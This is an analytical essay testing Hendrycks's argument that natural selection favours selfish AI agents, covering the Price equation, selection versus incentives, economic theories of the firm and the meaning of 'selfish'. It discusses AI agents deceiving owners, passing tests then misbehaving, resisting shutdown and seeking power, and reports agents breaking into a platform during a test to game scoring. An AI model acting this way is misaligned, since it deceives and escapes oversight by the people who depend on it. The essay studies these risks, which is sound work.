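# Does natural selection favor selfish AI agents? The 2023 argument tested premise by premise

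## The 2023 argument and its premises

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is a paper on the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. He released it in March 2023 and last revised it that July. It concerns AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and act with some independence. Hendrycks argues that companies and armies will compete by using such agents, and that this competition will shape the agents much as natural selection shapes animals. He expects that the agents that spread will tend to deceive people, gather power and keep themselves running. If they also surpass people in intelligence, he argues, humanity could lose control of its future.

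Hendrycks wrote for a wide audience. The paper has almost no mathematics, uses lions, cuckoos and Volkswagen's emissions tests as examples, and puts the exact definitions in an appendix. He soon retold the argument for readers of TIME magazine in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), and a section of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a longer survey of AI dangers, draws heavily on it. The argument also appears in *Evolutionary Pressures*, a section of his textbook, and in his lecture slides, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

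The economist Tyler Cowen responded quickly in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He called Hendrycks a serious person, noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and asked for a formal model instead of a string of verbal arguments. Three years later, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) called the paper "seminal" and reported that three researchers, including the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry, had joined the debate with an article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Hendrycks has since moved toward stronger remedies. In November 2026 he called for an indefinite pause on the largest AI training runs, according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). The panel's moderator said that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier.

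### Natural selection and the Lewontin conditions

In a population of wolves, some have longer legs than others, and pups take after their parents. If long legs help wolves catch prey they would otherwise narrowly miss, long-legged wolves will raise more pups, and the next generation will have slightly longer legs on average. Over many generations, the population can change a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses long-legged wolves to illustrate what it calls the "capacious" sense of the term, in which natural selection means this whole cycle rather than just one cause within it.

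The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the cycle its standard summary. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls the result perhaps the most commonly cited formulation. In the order and roughly the terms that Hendrycks uses, the conditions are:

- **Variation:** the members of a population differ in some trait.
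- **Retention:** later members resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential spread:** variants with different traits become more or less common at different rates. Hendrycks calls this differential fitness.

Lewontin pointed out that these conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural inheritance would serve as well as genes. Nor do they require competition for scarce resources. His example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If each strain starts from one cell, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, the faster strain will outnumber the slower by about a thousand to one after ten hours.

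Hendrycks uses this generality to apply the idea outside biology. His appendix applies the three conditions to examples including languages, legal systems, musical genres and car designs, and his main software example is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator displayed static pages. Later ones offered different features, such as Google Chrome's support for video, tabs, pop-up blocking and extensions (variation). Each release built on the code of the last, and rivals imitated what worked (retention). People downloaded the browsers they preferred and abandoned the others (differential spread). Internet Explorer lost its users despite Microsoft's monopoly, as it grew slow and incompatible with newer sites. Microsoft retired it in 2022 in favor of Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Chrome.

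For a formal footing Hendrycks points to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Write *z* for the amount of a trait that an individual has and *w* for the number of successors it leaves. The change in the population's average *z* from one generation to the next then satisfies

average *w* × change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

The first term on the right is the covariance between *z* and the number of successors. It is zero if everyone has the same *z*, or if *z* is uncorrelated with the number of successors. The second term is the average change in *z* from predecessor to successor, weighted by how many successors each predecessor leaves. The equation does not depend on genes, so it can also describe a population of AI agents. Suppose half of the agents have some trait, and people make three exact copies of every agent with it and one exact copy of every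 agent without it. The second term is then zero, and the share with the trait rises from 50 to 75 percent.

In the appendix, Hendrycks adds a condition from Godfrey-Smith. The trait must help cause the extra spread, so a trait that merely accompanies success does not qualify.

### The less optimistic story

Before its argument, the paper includes two short stories about how AI might develop, one hopeful and one less optimistic. The less optimistic story puts the argument in narrative form, and Hendrycks told a version of it in TIME. A chief executive acquires an AI assistant and lets it draft emails and suggest purchases. It does this better than the staff, so it gets full control of the inbox and, later, access to the bank accounts. After months without an error, the executive checks its work less often. The AI gets more open-ended tasks, such as planning a marketing campaign, designing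 the next product, and exploiting security flaws in a competitor's computer systems. Meanwhile, firms that restrict their AIs are visibly falling behind, which is a reason to hand over still more control. By the end, the executive's role is largely nominal, autonomous AI corporations run the economy, and people realize too late that they have lost control.

The paper's argument concerns which agents people delegate to, as well as how much they delegate. Hendrycks compares the process to a free market in which intense competition produces very successful companies that also pollute or mistreat their workers. He writes that agents willing to deceive, seek power and act immorally will propagate faster, until such traits dominate. The lecture slides summarize the argument in three steps. First, competition gives people a reason to reduce human control. Second, it also produces misaligned agents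 (agents whose aims diverge from what people want), because deception, self-preservation and power-seeking help an agent spread. Third, the misaligned agents undermine the remaining human control.

### The seven premises

Hendrycks divides the argument into two components: evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behavior, and natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. Each component contains several claims that could be true or false independently, and separating them gives seven premises.

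1. **Evolution tends to produce selfish behavior, and what makes animals and people cooperate will not protect people from AIs.** "Selfish" here means behaving in ways that spread oneself, often at others' expense, with or without intent. Hendrycks grants that nature is full of cooperation, but thinks that its usual sources, such as kinship and the exchange of favors, would bind AIs to one another. People would have little to offer AIs far more capable than themselves.

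2. **AI agents will differ.** Hendrycks expects many agents in place of a single all-powerful one. Individuals, corporations and militaries want different things from AI and will adapt it accordingly. A varied group of systems also tends to be more accurate and harder to disable than one system alone.

3. **Later agents will resemble earlier ones.** Developers copy and modify existing models, and agents can imitate other agents. Even a model that a developer trains from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Any degree of similarity is enough for Hendrycks's purpose.

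4. **Some agents will spread more than others, and competition rewards those with more autonomy and weaker constraints.** A constraint is a rule that limits how an agent may pursue its task, such as "never break the law". Hendrycks expects businesses that let AIs do more of the work to beat those that hold back, as a clothing maker with industrial looms beats one with hand looms. People will judge agents largely by results, so an agent that gets results by harmful means will look successful for as long as nobody notices the means.

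5. **Deception helps an agent spread.** Customers adopt a product that appears useful, whether or not it is. An agent that behaves well under test and badly afterwards will survive the test.

6. **Self-preservation and power-seeking help an agent spread.** Of two agents, one easy to deactivate and the other woven into a company's daily operations, the second is likelier to be running next year. An agent with more resources and influence will also do more for its owner, which encourages wider use.

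7. **Human choice cannot hold these pressures back, so natural selection dominates.** Developers could try to select for unselfish agents, but an agent may conceal the traits they are trying to remove, and a competitor may release a more selfish and more successful one anyway. Hendrycks thinks that competition dictates most of what people choose in AI, and for that reason declines to separate artificial selection from natural selection.

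The conclusion is that the most influential AI agents will be selfish. Hendrycks states this more firmly in some places than in others. When he sets out the argument, he writes that evolutionary forces "could" give these agents selfish tendencies, and in closing he writes that AIs "will likely" be selfish. In the slides, advanced AIs "will be" selfish.

The premises that agents differ, resemble their predecessors and spread at unequal rates are Lewontin's conditions applied to AI. If they hold, some selection will take place, but they don't determine which traits it will favor. To predict those traits, Hendrycks needs the general claim about selfishness and the more specific ones about autonomy, deception, self-preservation and power. The last premise concerns the strength of selection, which could occur and still be too weak to matter beside deliberate human design. Hendrycks allows that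 unprecedented global coordination could remove the competition that selection depends on. He also describes a feedback loop in which selfish agents are more likely to take control from people, and the loss of control allows more selfishness.

### Why evolution and not a training accident

Much of the earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk saw training as the source of the danger. Developers train a system toward one goal, but it ends up with another. For instance, it might come to value a means to its goal as a goal in itself. The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a powerful AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which takes over the world to do it. Hendrycks takes this example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

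Robustness is one of the two main reasons Hendrycks gives in the appendix for wanting a different foundation. The older scenarios often depend on a particular flaw in the training procedure or on a random failure, and he thinks such mechanisms are too fragile to show that AIs are likely to turn against people. Natural selection requires only the three conditions, and he believes that AI development plainly meets them. The remaining question is how strong the selection pressure will be. It will be stronger if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many varied agents, and if economic or international competition is intense.

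His other reason is realism about a world with many agents in it. An AI obsessed with paperclips would have to compete with AIs that had no such obsession, and Hendrycks expects it to do badly. On his view even the pursuit of power can reduce an agent's success if taken to an extreme, since agents face trade-offs as animals do. The two pictures differ on several further points:

| | Training goes wrong | Evolution |
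|---|---|---|
| AIs that matter | One, inside the leading lab | Many, acting in the world |
| The dangerous agent | A fanatical optimizer, a kind of idiot savant | Something like an invasive species |
| Intent | AIs intend to disempower people | Selfish behavior, with or without intent |
| Misalignment | Any amount ends in doom | Some amount is inevitable |
| How people lose | A sudden wipeout | Gradual erosion into a second-class species |
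| Remedy | One airtight technical solution | Many partial measures, social and technical |

The paper's remedies follow from its evolutionary argument. Hendrycks recommends research on AI safety, partly to remove unsafe agents from the population. He advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, and against building AIs that can suffer, because rights granted too early would limit people's control over which agents spread. He also urges companies and nations to cooperate closely enough to eliminate the competitive pressure.

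## How to tell a premise about selection from a premise about incentives

Hendrycks gives two kinds of reason for expecting selfish AI agents, and he often treats them as one. Early in the paper, he writes that "natural selection creates incentives for AI agents to act against human interests". But selection and incentives are separate explanations, and either can work without the other. Suppose every restaurant on a street serves salty food. The owners may know that customers like salt and season accordingly. Or each owner may follow a family recipe without thinking about salt, but the restaurants with bland recipes have closed. A visitor couldn't tell which had happened by tasting the food.

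An *incentive premise* follows from what identifiable actors want, know and can do. In AI, these actors are the developers who build models, the deployers who put them to use, and the users who deal with them directly. "Owners add salt to please their customers" is an incentive premise, and it would be just as true on the day the street opened. A *selection premise* depends on a population changing because some variants spread more than others, whether or not anyone wants the result. "Bland restaurants close more often" is a selection premise, and the closures take time to have any effect.

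The two kinds of premise need different evidence. Checking an incentive premise means finding out what the actors stand to gain and what they know. Checking a selection premise requires a population, a record of which variants spread, and some reason to think the trait caused them to spread. A remedy can also work differently in each case. If the restaurant owners season on purpose, a tax on salt would change the menus within weeks. If they don't, the tax would work only by putting restaurants out of business.

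Showing that AI agents meet Lewontin's three conditions (variation, retention and differential spread) doesn't settle which explanation is right. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?*, their reply to Hendrycks, that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Any process that meets them counts as natural selection in a minimal sense, including many ordinary markets, such as the market for web browsers. Blind selection also requires that nobody purposefully chooses which variants continue. Boudry and Friederich's main complaint is that Hendrycks establishes minimal selection and then draws conclusions that need blind selection.

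### Three questions

Three questions help to sort the premises.

1. **Foresight.** Would the premise still hold if every actor chose once, knowing the consequences, and no population had a history? If so, incentives are enough to support it.
2. **Unwanted effects.** Would it still hold if nobody wanted the effect? If so, something other than people's aims can support it, and selection is the obvious candidate.
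3. **Response to change.** Do the two readings predict different responses to a change, such as a new fine? If so, observing a response will help to show which one is at work.

"Wanting" an outcome has to include knowingly accepting it. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river isn't trying to pollute it, but wants the savings and knows that pollution will result. Pollution of this kind is a side effect of incentives, and it would occur even if every factory owner chose only once.

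Some premises hold both when people act with foresight and when nobody wants the effect. On the salty street, shrewd owners would add salt, and careless owners who didn't would go out of business. Either incentives or selection would be enough to produce the salt, so the fact that incentives *could* produce it doesn't show that they did. For such premises, the response to a change is the most useful of the three tests.

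### One hundred firms

Suppose 100 firms of equal size each run ten copies of an AI agent. Fifty firms use a constrained agent, which follows the rule "never break the law". The other 50 use a loose agent, which follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" (both rules are Hendrycks's examples). The loose agent has more options and makes more money.

In case A, the managers of 20 constrained firms see that rivals with loose agents have higher profits, and they switch. No firm grows or shrinks. Seventy firms now run loose agents.

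In case B, no firm switches. Customers buy on price and know nothing about the agents. The loose firms undercut the constrained firms and grow until each runs 14 copies, while the constrained firms shrink to 6 copies each. There are still 50 firms of each type.

Either way, 700 of the 1,000 copies are now loose, up from 500, so a survey of the agents would give the same result.

In case A, the premise that loose agents will become more common is about incentives. It would hold with foresight, because managers who had known the profits from the start and cared about nothing else would all have chosen loose agents, and the share would have been 100 percent at once. It would not hold if nobody wanted the effect, because managers who refused loose agents on principle would never have switched.

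In case B the premise holds even though no manager acts to bring it about. The foresight question is harder, because the answer depends on why the constrained firms kept their agents constrained. If their managers hadn't noticed the profits, foresight would have led them to adopt loose agents too, and incentives would also have been enough. If they had noticed but kept the constraint because they thought it right, foresight would change nothing, and the loose share would stay at 50 percent until the market began to shrink their firms. Hendrycks needs this second version for his argument that responsible developers can't protect everyone else by their own restraint.

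Suppose the government now fines every firm that runs a loose agent, by more than the agent's extra profit. The managers in case A would see that loose agents had become less profitable and switch back, perhaps before anyone had paid a fine. The loose share could fall from 70 percent to zero in a week. In case B, the managers who ignored the profits also ignore the fine, so they keep their agents, pay the fine and lose business. If the fine exactly swaps the growth rates, the loose firms shrink to 0.6 times their size in each period and the constrained firms grow to 1.4 times theirs. The loose share then falls to 50 percent after one period and 30 percent after two.

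The difference is even clearer if constrained agents had already died out before the fine. Managers who respond to incentives can write the old rule back in. Selection can only work on variants that exist, so in a world like case B the fine would make every firm poorer without changing the mix of agents, until somebody happened to try a constraint again. An announced fine that nobody collects also helps tell the two premises apart, because it may influence managers who plan ahead but has no effect on firms that only grow or shrink.

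Real markets mix the two cases, of course. Some deployers copy their rivals while others lose customers to them.

### The Price equation on the two cases

The Price equation might seem to be a way to separate the cases. Let *z* be 1 for a loose agent and 0 for a constrained one, so that the average of *z* is the loose share. The total number of copies stays at 1,000, so the average of *w*, the number of successors, is 1, and the equation shortens to

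change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

The second term on the right is the transmission term.

The equation follows in a few steps. An individual's successors have an average trait value of *z* + Δ*z*, so the new population average is E(*w* × *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*). By the definition of covariance, E(*w* × *z*) equals Cov(*w*, *z*) plus the average *w* times the average *z*. Since the average *w* is 1, that product is the old population average, and subtracting it from the new average gives the equation. These steps use only algebra, so the equation holds for any population, whatever causes the change.

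In case B, 500 loose copies become 700, a spread rate of 1.4, and 500 constrained copies become 300, a rate of 0.6. The loose copies, which are half the original total, have *z* = 1, so E(*w* × *z*) is 0.5 × 1.4, or 0.7. Subtracting the old average of 0.5 leaves a covariance of 0.2. All copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero.

In Case A, the 20 firms that switch delete 200 constrained copies, which leave no successors, and install 200 loose ones, which count as successors of the loose agents already in use. The rates are again 1.4 and 0.6, and the covariance is 0.2.

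But we could just as well count case A by firms. Every firm survives, so each has exactly one successor, itself, and *w* is 1 for all of them. Since *w* doesn't vary, its covariance with *z* is zero. Twenty firms in 100 have gone from *z* = 0 to *z* = 1, so the whole 0.2 is now in the transmission term.

| | Case B, by agents | Case A, by agents | Case A, by firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread rate, loose | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
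| Spread rate, constrained | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Covariance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Transmission term | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Change in loose share | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For case A, the last two columns differ only in the unit of counting. The equation gives the size of the change and divides it into parts, but it doesn't identify the cause. So a positive covariance between looseness and spread among AI agents is no evidence that the selection is blind, because the same figure would appear if a manager had picked every agent with care.

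Counting by firms, weighted by size, helps a little. In case B no firm changes its agent, so the transmission term stays at zero under this count too. Comparing the two counts can therefore distinguish firms that switch agents from firms that grow, but it can't explain why they switched or grew. Godfrey-Smith also cautions that biologists can write the equation in several exact forms, which assign the joint effect of inheritance and reproductive success to different terms. He finds no principled reason to prefer one form.

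### Godfrey-Smith's stricter conditions

The causal condition that Hendrycks takes from Godfrey-Smith belongs to a stricter set of three. Together they are sufficient for a trait to evolve by natural selection in a population whose generations don't overlap:

1. The trait varies.
2. The trait covaries with how much individuals leave behind, and this is partly because the trait itself helps to cause it.
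3. The next generation retains the variation, with no bias in one direction.

Godfrey-Smith referred to the number of offspring, which Hendrycks replaces with "the quantity of information left by individuals" to include things that don't reproduce.

The causal requirement excludes traits that spread by accident or only because they accompany the real cause. Suppose that every loose agent happens to run on a cheaper model, and that customers choose it for the price. Looseness will spread without contributing to the agents' success, since they would sell just as well if they were made strict. Godfrey-Smith considers excluding such cases statistically, by comparing each individual's actual success with its expected success and attributing the difference to chance. He rejects this because an expected value can itself result from an accident. Instead, he simply requires that the trait be part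 of the cause. He concedes that this may look crude, but thinks words capture it better than any existing formula.

The rule against bias is a response to an example by the philosopher Robert Brandon. Twelve people fall into three equal groups by wealth. Two of the richest group have two children each, two of the poorest have none, and everybody else has one. Wealth also runs in families. The next generation still has the same distribution of wealth as the last, because some of the children are poorer than their parents, and in Brandon's figures this exactly cancels the effect of the rich having more children. Similarly, AI agents that follow the constraint loosely might win more customers in every round, but the population need not get any looser if developers train each new version to follow the constraint again.

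Case B meets the stricter conditions if looseness made the firms grow. Case A also meets them if we count agents, because the managers chose loose agents to raise profits. Looseness therefore helped cause its own spread, through the managers' judgment. Case A fails if we count firms, since there is no covariance and the entire change comes from a bias in one direction.

So the stricter conditions exclude accidents but not deliberate choice, and Godfrey-Smith never meant them to exclude choice. He remarks that preference and choice are important causes in many cases that biologists call natural selection, with or without human involvement. Hendrycks goes further and suggests that nearly all industrial AI development can be read as natural selection. That may be a fair use of the term, but it makes the term useless for separating his premises about selection from those about incentives. One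 still has to ask whether the effect would occur even if people foresaw it, and whether it would appear if nobody wanted it.

### Alchian, Penrose and the theory of the firm

In the early 1950s, economists had much the same dispute about business firms. The standard theory assumed that firms maximize profits, and critics objected that no manager knows enough to do that. Armen Alchian thought that most of the theory's predictions would hold without the assumption. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that the firms that survive in an uncertain world are the ones that make a profit, whether by reasoning or by luck.

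In his illustration, thousands of travelers set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gas stations. Before long everyone still moving is on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the gas supplies then move to a different road, some of the stranded travelers can start again, so the pattern of traffic changes although no traveler has changed course.

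Alchian also gave a more practical example, similar to the test with the fine. Wages rise, and an economist who interviews businessmen finds that none of them intends to adjust his labor force. Firms that already use less labor relative to capital now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive. The average firm will come to use less labor, as the textbook predicts, even though no one decided on it. Alchian concluded that individual motivation and foresight are sufficient for such results but not necessary. In terms of the three questions, the prediction holds with foresight and also when nobody wants the effect.

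Alchian did not claim that businesspeople lack purposes. After the extreme case, he added imitation, in which firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and he treated it as the economic counterpart of heredity. His evolutionary account therefore also includes Case A, where managers copy profitable rivals.

He also allowed for luck. He borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the early winner loses the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm may likewise last a century through luck alone. If an AI agent stays in use for a long time, that is poor evidence that its traits kept it there, unless we know how many agents started out.

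Edith Penrose objected in a 1952 reply in the *American Economic Review* that biological analogies suggest explanations that bypass people's "conscious willed decisions" (quoted in Liberty Fund 2017). Firms want profits and act to get them, so a theory that leaves out this motive lacks its best explanation. Natural selection can only act on strategies that somebody has tried, and Liberty Fund reads Penrose as insisting that an entrepreneur must first notice an opportunity that others have missed. She thought that calling an innovation a chance mutation leaves it unexplained.

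Levallois writes in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* that Penrose also worried about the political effects of such analogies. She warned that they draw attention away from ethics and public policy, and give the growth of firms an aura of "naturalness" and even inevitability. She had in mind the social Darwinists of the previous century, and cited John D. Rockefeller's description of the growth of a large business as the survival of the fittest. Penrose softened later in life and praised evolutionary work in economics. But in 2007, after her death, economists were still arguing over whether to begin from evolutionary theory or from the observed behavior of firms, and Levallois doubts that analysis alone will settle the dispute.

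Alchian seems right about what selection can do, and Penrose about when we can do without it. His argument works best where there are many varied participants who can't foresee what will succeed. It adds less where a few well-informed developers watch one another closely and change course before the market forces them to. Her warning about inevitability also applies to AI. If constraints loosen because managers choose to loosen them, a law that changes their profits can quickly reverse this, which is easy to overlook when the process is described as natural selection.

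### The AI's own goals, and four verdicts

An AI agent might also act selfishly because doing so serves its goals. Neither economist had to consider this possibility, since firms' products don't usually have plans of their own. The usual version of this idea is *instrumental convergence*. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has plenty of resources, so a capable planner would tend to seek both. Boudry and Friederich treat this as a separate argument from the evolutionary one and set it aside, since it would apply even to a system with no evolutionary history.

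Hendrycks makes the same distinction in his appendix, where he contrasts instrumental convergence with what he calls "fitness convergence", in which agents come to share a trait because those without it are less likely to spread. But his own argument uses both kinds of premise. He writes that an AI that doesn't preserve itself is by definition less likely to propagate, which is a point about selection. Elsewhere he writes that many agents will develop self-preservation because they must keep functioning to achieve their goals, which is a point about one agent's planning and doesn't require a population.

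A premise about an AI's own goals can look like one about selection, because goals and selection can each produce a trait that nobody wants. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a single agent with no rivals, predecessors or copies. If that agent would still show the trait, selection isn't needed to explain it.

That gives four possible verdicts on a premise:

| Verdict | If actors choose once, with foresight | If nobody wants the effect | What would remove the support |
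|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Holds | Fails | Changing what people gain or know |
| Selection | Fails | Holds | Changing which agents spread, or what new versions retain |
| Both | Holds | Holds | Both of these changes together |
| The AI's own goals | Holds, even for a lone agent | Holds | Changing the goals that the agent acquires in training |

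## What "selfish" means, and whether evolution produces it

"Selfish" usually describes a motive, but Hendrycks uses the word for effects. He defines selfish behavior as behavior that helps the one doing it to spread, often at others' expense, and altruistic behavior as behavior that helps others to spread. Intentions don't matter, so an animal can be selfish in this sense without knowing anything about reproduction. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass. A grazing animal then eats the ant, and the fluke infects the animal's liver. Another is the male lion that kills a rival's cubs, after which their mother is ready to mate sooner.

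This is close to normal usage in biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, biologists decide whether an action is altruistic by its consequences for reproduction, so they can apply the word to insects that presumably have no conscious thoughts.

In his appendix, Hendrycks judges selfishness by counting copies of information instead of individuals. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic if we count bees, but selfish on this "information-centered view", because it shares information with its siblings and the queen, and its death helps that information spread. For the same reason, he often describes AIs as selfish when they are altruistic toward other AIs but not toward humans.

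Most of the AI examples in the appendix involve no bad motive either. An agent that automates a task and leaves people jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it doesn't know what a human is. So has an agent that says "ouch!" or pleads not to be turned off, because some people will then want to protect it, whether or not it can feel anything. Hendrycks also includes AIs that imitate dead relatives, technologies that addict their users, and AIs that help build infrastructure so complicated that only AIs can run it.

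One of his examples fits the definition badly. He calls an AI selfish if it helps people develop more capable but less interpretable AIs, because this reduces human oversight. But it's hard to see whose copies have increased. The new model will probably replace the helper, which would shorten the time the helper stays in use. The helper counts as selfish only if we credit it with the spread of AI in general. The information-centered view permits this, because one can always choose a larger body of shared information, but this makes the definition so flexible that almost anything could count as selfish.

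### Four hard cases

An agent that meets Hendrycks's definition is selfish *in the spreading sense*. An agent is selfish *in the ordinary sense* if it puts its own continuation or gain above the interests of the people it serves or affects. Boudry and Friederich suggest a test for something like the ordinary sense. By their test, an AI is selfish to the extent that its unconditional goals include its own continued existence, and potentially its reproduction, regardless of what its designers wanted. They mean the test for systems that have some understanding of what they are and how they affect the world, which a chess program lacks.

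| Case | Spreading sense | Ordinary sense |
|---|---|---|
| A faithful assistant that sells well | Yes | No |
| An addictive app | Yes | No, though its makers may be |
| A worker bee that dies for the hive | Yes if we count information, no if we count bees | No |
| An agent that lies to its owner | Only if lying helps it spread | Only if it lies for its own benefit |

The assistant is the most awkward case for Hendrycks. If it tells the truth, does what its owner wants and switches off when told to, and people buy a million copies for these reasons, then its behavior has increased its propagation, partly at the expense of rival products and perhaps of human assistants. By the definition, both the assistant and the liver fluke are selfish.

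The addictive app has no interests of its own to put first, but the company that makes it does. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry compares such products to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible, and he attributes the harm to the desire for profit.

Whether a lie is selfish depends on why the agent tells it and whether it helps the agent spread. An agent might tell its owner that a report is finished when it isn't. If it lies to avoid being replaced and the lie works, the lie is selfish in both senses. If it lies because it learned in training that people reward cheerful answers, the lie could still help it spread, even though the agent has no interest in surviving. If the owner finds out and cancels the subscription, the lie has reduced the agent's spread, whatever the motive.

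Real incidents can be just as hard to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* saw this as "functional self-preservation". METR, an independent evaluator, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Breaking in for that reason is ruthless, and one could call a better score a gain for the agent, but it is not much evidence that the agents wanted to survive or multiply.

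### A premise that is nearly true by definition

In the spreading sense, behavior is "selfish" if it helps the agent that has it to spread. The claim that evolution produces selfish behavior is then close to a truism, because selection makes such behavior common and removes behavior that reduces an agent's spread. There are exceptions, since a trait can also become common by luck or by accompanying another trait that helps agents spread. The claim holds equally well whether the assistants in a population improve their owners' lives or ruin them.

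Hendrycks writes in his introduction that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, meaning "they will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". His conclusion depends on this claim about motives, which doesn't follow from the definition of selfishness. The best-selling assistant is selfish by that definition but may be fully motivated to cooperate.

Hendrycks could reply that people can suffer without anyone wishing them harm, as the ant does. Boudry agrees that a virus can cause havoc without wanting to kill anyone. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, similarly argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. These points are true, but the last step of Hendrycks's argument, where people try to contain the agents and fail, still needs motives. He contrasts AI with a nuclear meltdown, in which the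 radiation spreads but isn't trying to, and says the problem is especially hazardous if AIs intend to act selfishly. If an agent spreads without caring whether it does, people who notice the harm can withdraw it without outwitting it.

Boudry and Friederich compare this use of "selfish" with the biologist Richard Dawkins's image of the selfish gene. An organism soon dies, but its genes can persist through copies for many generations, so it can be useful to picture the genes as scheming for their own survival. We can infer little about an organism's character from this image, because selfish genes can produce an altruistic animal, such as the bee.

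The image becomes less useful still when people do the selecting. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears and fluffy fur because people like cute dogs. Boudry and Friederich write that describing the dogs' genes as cleverly manipulating human breeders is misleading but not strictly wrong, and adds nothing to that explanation. They think talk of selfish replicators (things that get copied) helps mainly when nobody is selecting on purpose.

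Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are less willing to give up such talk. In their original PNAS article, which Boudry quotes, they ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar or cannabis for more THC. Boudry replies that if AIs will manipulate us only in the way sugar beet does, the worry is a familiar one about addiction.

Boudry and Friederich seem right about spaniels, but some cases fall in between. Suppose an app company tries thousands of small changes and keeps those that increase the time people spend on the app, with no idea why they work. The company chose the criterion, but nobody had the resulting features in mind. What let those features survive the trials may explain them better than what the designers intended. They are still selfish only in the spreading sense.

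The evidence for ordinary selfishness is better where nobody controls the copying. Boudry and Friederich accept that blind selection tends to produce animals bent on survival and dominance, and that AIs competing for many generations without human supervision could well turn out the same way. The abstract of the PNAS article, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, makes a stronger claim, that copying without human control regularly leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. One such system is Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It has produced parasites, and parasites of parasites. This shows how easily spreading at others' expense evolves when nobody chooses which programs get copied, but because Tierra's programs have no motives, it doesn't show whether a wish to survive would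 evolve too.

### Reciprocity and what people can offer

The first premise also includes the claim that the natural sources of cooperation will not protect people from AIs. Hendrycks's examples of cooperation include vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for group members that haven't fed, and chains of bacteria in which roughly every tenth cell kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. It matters whether each mechanism behind such behavior acts on dispositions that agents inherit or gives an agent a reason to cooperate.

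Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favor. Indirect reciprocity means helping to gain a good reputation, which brings help from others. Hendrycks expects both to work only while people can be useful to AIs. He observes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens because we have no strong reciprocal relationship with them, and that AIs much more capable than people would be in the same position toward us.

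This is an argument about bargaining power. Reciprocity can be an inherited habit, but a single agent with no ancestors could weigh the same costs and benefits. The argument therefore depends on what people can still offer, which at present is a great deal. They own the computers, pay for the electricity, and decide which agents to copy and which to delete, so they have a hold over agents that ravens don't have over us.

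Someone who is worse at everything can still have something to trade. Suppose that in an hour an AI can draft 100 contracts or inspect 50 buildings, while a person can draft one contract or inspect five buildings. In the time one inspection takes, the AI could draft two contracts, but the person could draft only a fifth of one. Both therefore gain if the AI drafts one contract for the person in exchange for each inspection. The advantage disappears if the AI can use few resources to run another copy of itself for the inspections, or if supporting the person takes more resources than the inspections are worth. Superior ability alone therefore doesn't establish Hendrycks's conclusion. AIs would also have to be able to get what they need with few resources and without human consent.

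Cooperation of this kind doesn't depend on kindness, as experiments with evolving robots illustrate. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an arena in which ten small robots pushed tokens toward a wall. A large token took at least two robots to move and earned a point for the whole group, while a small one earned a point only for the robot that pushed it. When there were only large tokens, so no robot could score alone, the robots evolved to push them together, according to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*. When there were both kinds, groups of unrelated robots evolved to push the small ones instead.

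If people lose their bargaining power, AIs will have one less reason to help them. That doesn't make AIs hostile. People, for example, mostly leave ravens alone. Hendrycks's comparison with gorillas is a better warning, since most people don't want to harm gorillas but still put them at risk of extinction by using the world for human purposes. Indifferent AIs could endanger people in the same way if their needs conflicted with ours. The argument therefore needs a separate premise, about what AIs will want and how much of the world they will need for it, to get from the failure of reciprocity to a catastrophe.

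### Hamilton's rule

Kin selection favors helping relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes, including any genes that cause the helping. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a helpful behavior will spread when

*rb* > *c*

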